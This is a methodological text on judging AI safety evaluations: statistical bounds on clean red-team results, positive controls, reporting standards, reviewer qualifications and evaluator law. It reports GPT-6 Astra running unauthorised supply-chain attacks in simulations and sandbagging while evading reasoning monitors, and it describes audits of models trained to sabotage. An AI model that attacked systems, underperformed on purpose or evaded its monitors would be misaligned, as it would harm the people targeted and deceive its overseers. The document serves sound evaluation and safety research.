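If a model produces harm in a share p of independent trials, the chance that it produces none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 40 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. For 520 trials, the number of requests in AdvBench, it is 0.57%, or one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers (7.5% and 0.58%) without a calculator. A report that gives 0.71% for 520 clean trials is also correct, because it uses a two-sided interval, which sets the bound where a clean result has a 2.5% chance instead of 5%.

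A model whose rate of harmful responses is under the 0.57% bound can still produce many of them. If the true rate is 0.1%, the model has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of producing no harmful responses in a 520-request test. Over a million similar requests, it would produce about 1,000.

Rates this low occur in practice. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 of its internal coding tasks. The monitoring system raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, about one per 1,600 tasks. A random sample of 520 tasks would have had about a 72% chance of containing no flags. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags, and a sample of the same size would have had about a 50% chance of missing them all.

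The bound assumes the trials are independent. If the 520 requests are variations on 50 templates, they carry less information, and the true bound is higher. The bound also applies only to the kind of request tested, so a clean result on typed requests puts no limit on failures with scanned prescriptions.

### How much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026, Bandana Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two possibilities, an unsafe model with harm rate p and an acceptable one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by its chance from the acceptable one:

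likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

Finding no harm in 520 requests is good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. With a harm rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77, so a reviewer who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 44%. With a harm rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.0054 / 0.0738 = 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

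Kaur's table shows how quickly the required sample size grows. The odds are those of the unsafe model against the acceptable one.

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Hold the unsafe model's chance of passing below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
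| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second-row figure at 0.1% is ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up to 2,995. The third-row figure at 1% is ln 0.1 / ln(0.99/0.995) = 457.1, rounded up to 458.

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean result has to cut those odds to a hundredth. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Within that limit, a clean result could not halve the odds if the harm rate were below about 0.0014%. For such harms, Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

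Kaur says that above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 for a 1% rate and 520 requests. This is easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the acceptable model. The unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times, so even one failure lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 13%, while a clean result lowers it to 7%. Kaur notes in the body of the paper that a single failure can favour the acceptable model, but the abstract could leave a reader wrongly thinking that a clean run cancels out a failure. One reproduced failure still proves that the model can produce the harm, even if another run is clean.

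The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's lab, and its harm rates are assumptions. A reviewer can check the arithmetic but still has to decide which column of the table applies, and nobody knows the true rate for the rarest and worst harms.

### Methods that succeed against safe systems too

For any method of looking for harm, including sending a fixed list of requests, the value of a clean result depends on how often the method finds harm in an unsafe system (q₁) and how often it reports harm in an acceptable one (q₀). The likelihood ratio for one clean trial is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for three methods.

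| Finds harm in an unsafe system | Reports harm in an acceptable system | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

All three methods have an attack success rate of 90% against unsafe systems. But the last one is equally likely to give a clean result whether the system is acceptable or unsafe, so a clean result from it isn't evidence of either. In the dose example, this could happen if testers pressed the model until it discussed a dangerous dose and the grader counted any discussion as approval. The grader would then fail a careful model that explained why the dose was dangerous as often as a careless one. A report therefore also has to give the method's success rate on an acceptable system.

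(A caption in the paper says that the evidence from two such methods differs by two orders of magnitude. On the paper's own figures, one clean trial with the first method carries about five times as much evidence as one with the second, measured by the logarithm of the ratio. The argument survives the correction.)

### What counts as one trial

An expert attacker might send a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply. These aren't independent trials, because an expert who never thinks of hiding an instruction in a scanned prescription will leave it out of all 100. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A clean result from 100 independent trials would put the harm rate below 3%, but with n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so the clean result rules out very little by itself.

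A skilful expert's campaign of 100 messages is more likely to find a fault than a single message is, but testers have to measure that likelihood separately. For a second trial, somebody else has to start from the beginning without knowing what the first expert tried.

This makes a large difference to the dose example. If each of the five testers pursued eight goals and learned from one to the next, there were five campaigns, and five clean campaigns give a bound of 45%. The 7.2% calculated earlier would apply only if the 40 goals were independent. The 45% is also a bound on how often a whole campaign finds anything, rather than on how often a single goal succeeds, as the 7.2% is. The campaign rate matters more if the pharmacies fear a determined attacker.

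Reports can be unclear about the unit even when they give exact counts. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been from 4 to 20.

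### Positive controls

A positive control is a system known to have the behaviour testers are looking for. If they can't find the behaviour there, failing to find it in another system means very little. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used positive controls to test the audits Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and left two others benign. A human auditor, working with an automated one, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

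The human auditor classified all five correctly. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries averaged over thousands of transcripts, which hid the incriminating ones. The human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A clean summary from that automated auditor would therefore have been weak evidence of safety.

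Five models are too few to estimate the audit's error rates precisely. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% (the one-sided 95% limit, 0.05^(1/3)), and clearing two benign models out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also made no attempt to hide, so the measured detection rate would be too high for a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

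OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. The monitors failed this positive control, so a reviewer can't conclude much when they find no deliberate underperformance in an ordinary test. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

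OpenAI also reports in the card that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, counts this among the card's unjustified claims about what Astra can't do. The criticism is fair unless OpenAI can show that its method finds such messages when they are there.

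When a model fails a test, another model's success on the same test can sometimes serve as the control. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Astra models' successes show that a capable model could complete the task with the test software, so a broken test can't explain Sol's failure.

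Sol's failure doesn't show that the testers elicited its best performance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the institute's caveat that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve results. It also reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. If Sol had the same advantage, its failure is stronger evidence that its abilities are limited.

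### What the report must disclose

A reviewer can't weigh a null result without knowing how hard the testers looked and what could have stopped them from finding or reporting a problem. The report should state:

- **Access.** Testers who can read a model's hidden reasoning may notice a plan that never appears in its answers. They should also say whether they tested the released version.
- **Hours.** This means the time each person spent attacking the system, not the number of weeks between the start and end of the project.
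- **The testers' skills.** Five pharmacists and five hackers would miss different faults in the dose model.
- **Safeguards.** A null result with filters switched on may show only that the filters worked. If an attacker later gets round them, the model underneath could still be dangerous.
- **Tools.** The report should list the attack software and scaffold, along with any limits on tokens or attempts.
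- **What the testers left out,** such as images or long conversations.
- **Who could edit the findings.** If the developer could remove a finding or block publication, an absence of bad results may reflect what it allowed the testers to say.

The number of hours spent testing matters because a fault that looks harmless at first can prove serious on further study. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that further analysis led to a way of combining the flaws with another kind of attack, which worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported that it found nothing exploitable.

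#### STREAM and a later template

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that covers part of this list. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard is for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to other fields.

Several of its requirements are especially useful for null results. A report should state in advance what result, if any, would "rule out" a dangerous capability. It should name the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and the elicitation methods. It should also say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Developers can withhold details that would help an attacker, but they should show them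 to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every requirement by describing a poor test in full. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for benchmarks, so its summary checklist has no entry for the hours attackers spent, their skills or who could edit the findings.

Kaur's paper includes a later template for null results in red teaming. It covers the unit of a trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the success rates on a positive control and on an acceptable system, and the strongest claim that the numbers support. It omits hours, skills and editing rights, so a reviewer has to combine it with the list above. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with even the basic counts, the exact numbers of failures and trials.

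### Two reports from the UK's AI Security Institute

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks such as generating data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A separate AI model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's actions.

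| Disclosure | What the report says |
|---|---|
| Access | Full reasoning for the three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, but not for GPT-5 |
| Hours | Not stated |
| Testers' skills | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Not stated |
| Tools | A modified version of Petri, an open-source testing tool, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator |
| Left untested | Other research tasks, other forms of sabotage, and models that wait for a trigger or for certainty that nobody will catch them |
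| Editing rights | Not stated |
| Number of trials | No total in the text |
| Positive control | None reported |

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, an earlier summary of the work on the Anthropic models, describes that work as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic. The collaboration is a reason to ask who could change the text, though it is not evidence of interference.

The missing positive control affects the main finding. An LLM judge flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs, and all the ones they reviewed were false alarms. Souly and colleagues explain that the judge was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. Models trained to sabotage, like the ones in Anthropic's audit experiment, would have provided confirmed examples. Testing the judge on those examples would also have shown how much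 sabotage it misses, which reviewing flagged runs can't reveal.

Without the number of runs, a reviewer can't calculate a bound, and the total alone wouldn't be enough. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks, and a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it quietly. Suppose a model refused 120 of 200 independent runs. The bound from the other 80 is 3.7%, compared with 1.5% from all 200. The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try again, so one run might contain several attempts that weren't independent. Souly and colleagues make this explicit by defining separate measures for the last attempt, any attempt and the average.

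The null result for GPT-5 is weaker than the others because the testers couldn't read its reasoning. The same limit affects the report's finding that GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it.

On ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use, but they could recognise the sabotage scenarios when asked. Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" that the early version of Opus 4.5 does not tend to sabotage safety research, which is about as much as their test design supports.

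The institute's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra includes a less obvious null result, for GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated open-source software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The institute disclosed that it had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and said the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation.

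GPT-5.5's zero attacks are weak evidence that it is safer than Sol in this respect. If every model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces the percentages for both Astra and Sol is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Zero attacks in 48 runs gives GPT-5.5's attack rate an upper bound of 6.1%, almost the same as Sol's measured rate. An exact test of 0 against 3 gives a p-value of about 0.24, so with 48 runs each, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol could easily be chance. Astra's 14 attacks are far too many to explain by chance.

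## Reaching a verdict, and who is qualified to give one

After the checks, a reviewer usually has a list of faults, because almost every evaluation has some. Counting them is of little use, since a benchmark with a dozen small errors may still support the claim based on it, while one careless line in a grading script can leave a claim unsupported.

### Grading the faults

A fault voids a claim if the results would look much the same whether the claim were true or false. A fault narrows a claim if the results still support the claim, but for only some of the patients, tasks or attackers the authors meant it to cover. A fault is repairable if the authors can remove it and report the new result. Rescoring stored responses may take an afternoon, while writing new items may take months, so the reviewer should name the repair as well as the fault.

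The same fault can invalidate one claim and leave another intact. Suppose a share f of a benchmark's items have wrong answers in the key. At worst, on every one of those items, the key marks the leading model right and its rival wrong when the reverse is true. Correcting each item would then shift the gap by two items, so the wrong answers can change the gap by at most 2f. If f is 6%, that is 12 points. A reported lead of 2 points could then be a deficit of 10, but a reported lead of 20 would still be a lead of at least 8. The worst case is very unlikely, but if a claim holds even then, the reviewer doesn't need to consider errors in the key any further. If f comes from a small sample, the reviewer should use the upper end of its interval.

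*Auditing the Audit*, a July 2026 preprint, gives a reason not to label every weak result "inconclusive". It sorts weak results into four groups, each with its own remedy:

- If the test can't answer the question in its present form, the authors should change the scope.
- If nobody has validated the grader, they should validate it.
- If the result fails a numerical check, for example because the model did no better than guessing, they should revise the evidence or the threshold.
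- If the result passes every check that exists so far but some checks are still missing, they can publish it as exploratory.

Reviewers should judge how serious a fault is separately from how confident they are that it exists. Contamination could invalidate a claim about new problems, but a reviewer who only suspects it should ask the authors for evidence before rejecting the paper.

### A review with four findings

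Suppose the company in the dose example expands its benchmark to 400 items and submits a paper claiming that its model catches prescribing errors in patients of all ages more accurately than its main rival. The grading script marks 352 of the model's answers correct (88.0%) and 336 of the rival's (84.0%). The company's model alone is right on 34 items and the rival alone on 18, and an exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04.

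| Finding | Effect on the claim | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The paper omits the prompt and the temperature | None yet, but nobody can repeat the run | Add the details |
| The script ignores units and accepted 12 of the model's answers and 2 of the rival's in grams instead of milligrams | Unknown until the company rescores the answers | Correct the script and rescore the stored responses |
| None of the patients is a child | Narrows it to adults | Change the wording or write new items |
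| Every item asks for a fresh calculation | Voids "catches prescribing errors" | Change the claim or build a test with wrong prescriptions in it |

After rescoring, the model has 340 correct answers (85.0%) and the rival 334 (83.5%). The model alone got 26 items right and the rival alone got 20, which gives a p-value of 0.46. The gap is 1.5 points, plus or minus 3.3. Repairing the bad script removed the company's evidence that its model is better, so a reviewer would have been wrong to call the fault minor just because it was easy to fix.

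To find the strongest claim that survives, the reviewer can take the authors' own sentence and replace each unsupported part with what they tested. "Catches prescribing errors" becomes "calculates doses", "patients of all ages" becomes "adults", and "more accurately than its main rival" has to go. The result would be:

*On 400 written items about adult patients, the model calculated the correct dose, units included, 85% of the time (95% interval 81% to 88%). The rival scored 83.5%, and the test does not show which model is better.*

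Rescoring also showed that the company's model was off by a factor of a thousand on 12 items and the rival on 2 others, a difference the company hadn't looked for. If the two models were equally prone to such errors, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.013. A pharmacy might care more about this difference than about the overall scores. But the reviewer noticed it while looking through the results, so it is a hypothesis to test on new items.

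The same four findings can justify different decisions. A conference could accept the paper once the company rewrites the claim, because a sound test of dose calculation may be worth publishing. A pharmacy that wants a model to check prescriptions should not rely on the paper, even after that revision.

### The knowledge each check takes

Few people could have made all four findings in that review and also judged the company's red teaming.

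| Check | Knowledge it takes | Who usually has it | Can a checklist or tool stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions and audits | Little specialist knowledge | Any careful reader | Mostly, since a list of places to search goes a long way |
| Match between claim and test | Measurement theory and subject matter | Psychometricians and social scientists, with someone who does the job in question | A checklist can prompt the questions but can't judge the answers |
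| Items and answer key | Subject matter | Practitioners or researchers in the right specialty | Partly, because tools find contradictions but miss many known faults |
| Grading scripts and test environment | Software | Programmers | Mostly for familiar faults, with an agent that does nothing and answers known to be right or wrong |
| LLM judge | Statistics, and subject matter for the human labels | A statistician working with practitioners | Software can do the correction, but people have to supply the labels |
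| Settings and elicitation | Software, and experience of running models | Engineers who run evaluations | A checklist can show what is missing from the report, but not whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Error bars and comparisons | Statistics | Many researchers for simple cases, statisticians for grouped items | Mostly, once somebody has decided which results are independent |
| Threat model and attacks | Security, and subject matter to judge the harm | Security researchers and experienced red teamers | Hardly, because a list contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of |
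| Null results | Statistics and security | Rarely one person | A formula gives the bound, but someone has to design the positive control |

One reviewer is enough to reject a claim if others can reproduce the fault. The programmer who finds the unit error doesn't need a pharmacist to confirm that the script accepted grams. Approving a claim is harder because a fault in any row could undermine it, and reviewers can't rule out faults in rows they can't check.

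A single reviewer can still approve some evaluations. A programmer could approve a set of short coding tasks if the only claim is that one model solved more of them than another. Both the tasks and the software require programming knowledge, the statistics are simple, and a mistake would do little harm. But a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs a biologist, someone experienced in elicitation, a statistician and someone who understands attackers, and a wrong approval could be disastrous.

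A team review may be less expensive than it seems, because a specialist doesn't have to review the whole paper. A pharmacist could check 20 dose items in two hours and report which answers are wrong, without reading about confidence intervals. The team does need one person who knows which rows nobody has covered, since three pharmacists would leave as many gaps in the software rows as one.

### How often qualified reviewers agree

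Adding a second reviewer with the *same* skills has a different benefit, which is to expose mistakes and judgement calls. Bean and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 46 of their 445 benchmark papers twice. Across 30 multiple-choice questions about each paper, the average Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that a reviewer who guesses picks each of the q options equally often:

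κ = (observed agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

A kappa of 0.524 corresponds to 76% agreement on questions with two options and 64% on questions with four. So the reviewers probably gave different answers between a quarter and a third of the time. The team had matched these experts to papers in their own areas, and many of the questions were only about what the authors had written. There is little reason to expect better agreement on harder matters, such as whether a threat model is realistic. Some of the disagreement may have been reasonable, though, since people can differ over whether a definition is widely accepted.

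Adding reviewers could make a verdict more accurate. Suppose a question has two options and a right answer, and each reviewer independently gets it right with probability r. Two reviewers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 76.2% means r² + (1 − r)² = 0.762, which gives r = 0.86. A majority of three such reviewers would be right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), or 95%.

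That improvement depends on the errors being independent. ScienceAgentBench's validators all missed the same defects, so a vote among them would not have caught those defects. Reviewers should at least write down their answers before discussing them, because a confident colleague can easily sway another reviewer.

### Audits that go wrong

A reviewer's own tools can also fail. *Auditing the Audit* examines audits that change a question's layout, which should not affect the score, or reverse its meaning, which usually should. The researchers ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks and recorded five kinds of failure in their own software.

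| Failure | Example | False impression |
|---|---|---|
| The change never reaches the model | The software relabelled the answer options, but the scoring program wrote its own prompt and ignored the new labels | The model looks robust |
| The parser misses answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong | Changes in layout seem to affect the model when they affect the parser |
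| The scoring departs from the benchmark's design | In CrowS-Pairs, which pairs more and less stereotyped sentences, the software treated the stereotyped one as correct | A score of 99% looks like fairness but shows a strong preference for stereotypes |
| The error bars ignore pairing | The analysis resampled the original and altered results separately, although they came from the same items | The uncertainty is wrong |
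| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | A ratio rewarded models for changing their answers, but on BBQ a fair model should not change its answer when the social group changes | A fair model looks like a broken benchmark |

The last failure has no technical fix. On BBQ, one model's answers didn't change when the researchers swapped the social groups. The model had scored only 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing rather than being perfectly fair.

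The researchers caused one of the faults themselves while repairing another. Their new scoring program for ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic text, looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. Usually neither was there, so the program defaulted to the more common label. The measured effect of changing the layout was therefore exactly zero, which could have been mistaken for a finding. The researchers discovered the fault only by reading the program's raw output. A reviewer should be suspicious of exact zeros and perfect scores, and check a repaired script as carefully as the original.

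According to the preprint, a competent engineer can catch an undelivered change, a bad parser or broken pairing without knowing what the benchmark is for. Spotting the other two problems takes someone who understands what the benchmark is meant to measure. This supports having a programmer work with someone who knows about measurement.

The study is small. It covers two models with 7 billion parameters each, 200 items per benchmark, one random seed and one prompt template, and the researchers examined only their own software. It therefore shows that these failures happen, but not how often. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have earned the label "confirmatory", because two of the six checks it requires were still only proposals.

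The researchers ask anyone who audits benchmarks for regulators to publish a log of the errors they found during the audit, including the wrong number each error produced and how much fixing the error changed that number. A reviewer can ask any auditor for such a log. If the log is empty, it is more likely that nobody looked for errors than that there were none.

### The NeurIPS rules for reviewers

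Conference reviewers work under rules that determine which of these checks they make. In its guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) asks them to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, and to consider what claims the authors make from their evaluation. It also sets mandatory checks for each of eight types of contribution. The main ones are:

- For a new dataset, reviewers check that they can open it without asking the authors, that it has a valid machine-readable description, and that the authors have documented its biases, limits and intended use.
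- For a benchmark, they check that the paper hides the authors' names. If the authors supply no code, reviewers decide whether the explanation is convincing.
- For evaluation software, they check that the code is available and runs. Without code, they should reject the paper unless the authors have a convincing reason.

The guidelines also include a useful question about whether another team could re-run a benchmark from the paper. But none of the mandatory checks requires a reviewer to solve an item, test a grader or recalculate an error bar. A conscientious reviewer could complete every mandatory check for the 400-item dose benchmark and still miss the unit error.

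NeurIPS classes red teaming under "Human-Centered and Interaction-Based Evaluation", alongside user studies. The mandatory checks for this category are that authors document approval from a research ethics board and confirm that they paid participants fairly. These checks protect the people who read harmful text, but they don't establish whether an attack success rate is meaningful, though the general guidance does ask reviewers to assess the rigour of the method. They also fit poorly when a program writes the attacks and no participants are involved.

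Reviewers don't have to read supplementary material. This could matter a great deal, because the paper can have only nine pages of main content and authors often put prompts, grader tests and full results elsewhere. NeurIPS (2026) states in its answers to authors' questions that datasets and code don't count as supplementary in this track, so the rule doesn't excuse a reviewer who never opens the dataset. If a claim depends on a grader and the evidence for that grader is only in a supplement, a competent reviewer reads the supplement anyway.

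Hiding the authors' names also limits what reviewers can check. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for the authors' identities, for example by searching preprint sites, so they can't freely search for earlier versions of the submission. They can still look for audits of any older benchmark whose items the submission reuses.

#### The ban on language models

NeurIPS forbids reviewers in this track to use language models or AI agents at any point in the review. Its stated reasons are that authors share their submissions in confidence and that researchers haven't yet agreed on good practice for such tools. The conference may reject a reviewer's own submissions for serious violations. The main track is running an experiment with approved language-model support, but this track is not part of it.

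There are good reasons for some of this. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a commercial chatbot has sent it to a company without the authors' permission. NeurIPS also forbids authors to hide instructions to language models in their papers, and such instructions can't affect a review written without a model.

The rule also bans automated audits of benchmark items, though the case for banning these is much weaker. BenchGuard found 20 of 24 known issues in 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15, and few volunteers with a four-week deadline would do the same work by hand. Confidentiality is not a concern if the dataset is already public, although some authors share theirs through a private link until the final version is due.

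The conference could run the audits itself. It already gives reviewers an automated report on each dataset's links, hosting and description. It could add a list of suspect items, produced by a tool running under the conference's confidentiality rules, and authors could respond during the existing rebuttal period. People would still have to check each flagged item, and a dataset could contain hidden instructions telling the tool to report no faults. Even so, reviewers would start with specific items to examine, which the current report doesn't give them.

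Bean and colleagues divided the work similarly, with a language model screening papers and experts making the final judgements. On 50 papers that people had also labelled, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84%. If precision and recall were equal, the model would have discarded about one relevant paper in six. That error rate is acceptable in a survey of 445 benchmarks, but not when a reviewer is looking for a single fatal fault.

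### What the law requires of evaluators

Governments have begun to specify who may judge AI developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The requirements for evaluators are in an appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises.

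California and Illinois have passed binding laws. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the text of California's law. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, which is an earlier text than the signed law.

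| | EU Code of Practice | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the standard | Outside evaluators who assess a model for systemic risk | Auditors who check the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law | Auditors who check whether a large developer of frontier models complies with the Act's safety rules |
| Start | Already published | January 1, 2029 | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
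| Competence | Relevant technical expertise, academic or professional | The people on an audit must together have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Independence | The evaluators must be independent and external | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence, and no auditing of one's own work | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the results |

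California requires auditors to have the right skills collectively, which fits the table of checks well because no one person is expected to do everything. The law doesn't require them to pass an exam. Auditors must register, list the standards they use and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can satisfy the competence and independence rules by following their profession's standards. Those standards cover competence in general terms, so a client should still ask which member of the team can read a grading script.

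Illinois requires an independent audit but doesn't register auditors. A column in The Korea Times (2026) credits the state with the first such requirement in the US, but complains that it provides no licence, certification or board to discipline auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require independent audits. California will register auditors under AB 1405, but that bill doesn't itself require anyone to hire one.

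The EU's evaluators test models, but the auditors in both states mainly check compliance. If a developer promises to run a benchmark before each release and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it kept its promise, even if the benchmark's answer key is full of errors. Neither state's text expressly requires the auditor to decide whether the benchmark measures what the developer says it does. An Illinois auditor might still consider that question, because the Act forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

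According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code also exempts a company from outside evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption makes the supply of qualified evaluators a safety matter, since a shortage can mean a model gets no outside evaluation.

#### Conflicts of interest

California has the strictest rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and had real responsibility for the matter under audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit, but these rules set no waiting period afterward. Illinois relies partly on disclosure, requiring the audit report to name the people involved, describe how the auditor manages conflicts and list any that exist.

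California and Illinois both let the developer pay the auditor, and it is hard to see who else would. A fixed fee removes the most obvious temptation, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract or early access to the next model. California's ban might cover such a case because it includes any "other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Illinois's ban on financial interests is less likely to cover it.

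A conflict of interest doesn't make a finding false, but it should count for much more when readers can't check the finding themselves. OpenZeppelin competes for work with the AI systems that EVMbench tests, but any programmer who knows the language can check its objections by running the disputed attacks. Readers can't do this when a finding depends on private items, unpublished transcripts or the author's judgement. If a company reports finding no sabotage in transcripts that nobody else may read, readers have to take its word on the point where it has most to gain.

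A reviewer who is building a rival benchmark may be the best-qualified person to find faults in a new one, but also has a reason to exaggerate them. NeurIPS bars its reviewers from passing papers to colleagues because it can't check those colleagues for conflicts of interest. Outside a conference, a reviewer can disclose a conflict of interest and attach the evidence for each fault, so that someone with nothing at stake can repeat the check.
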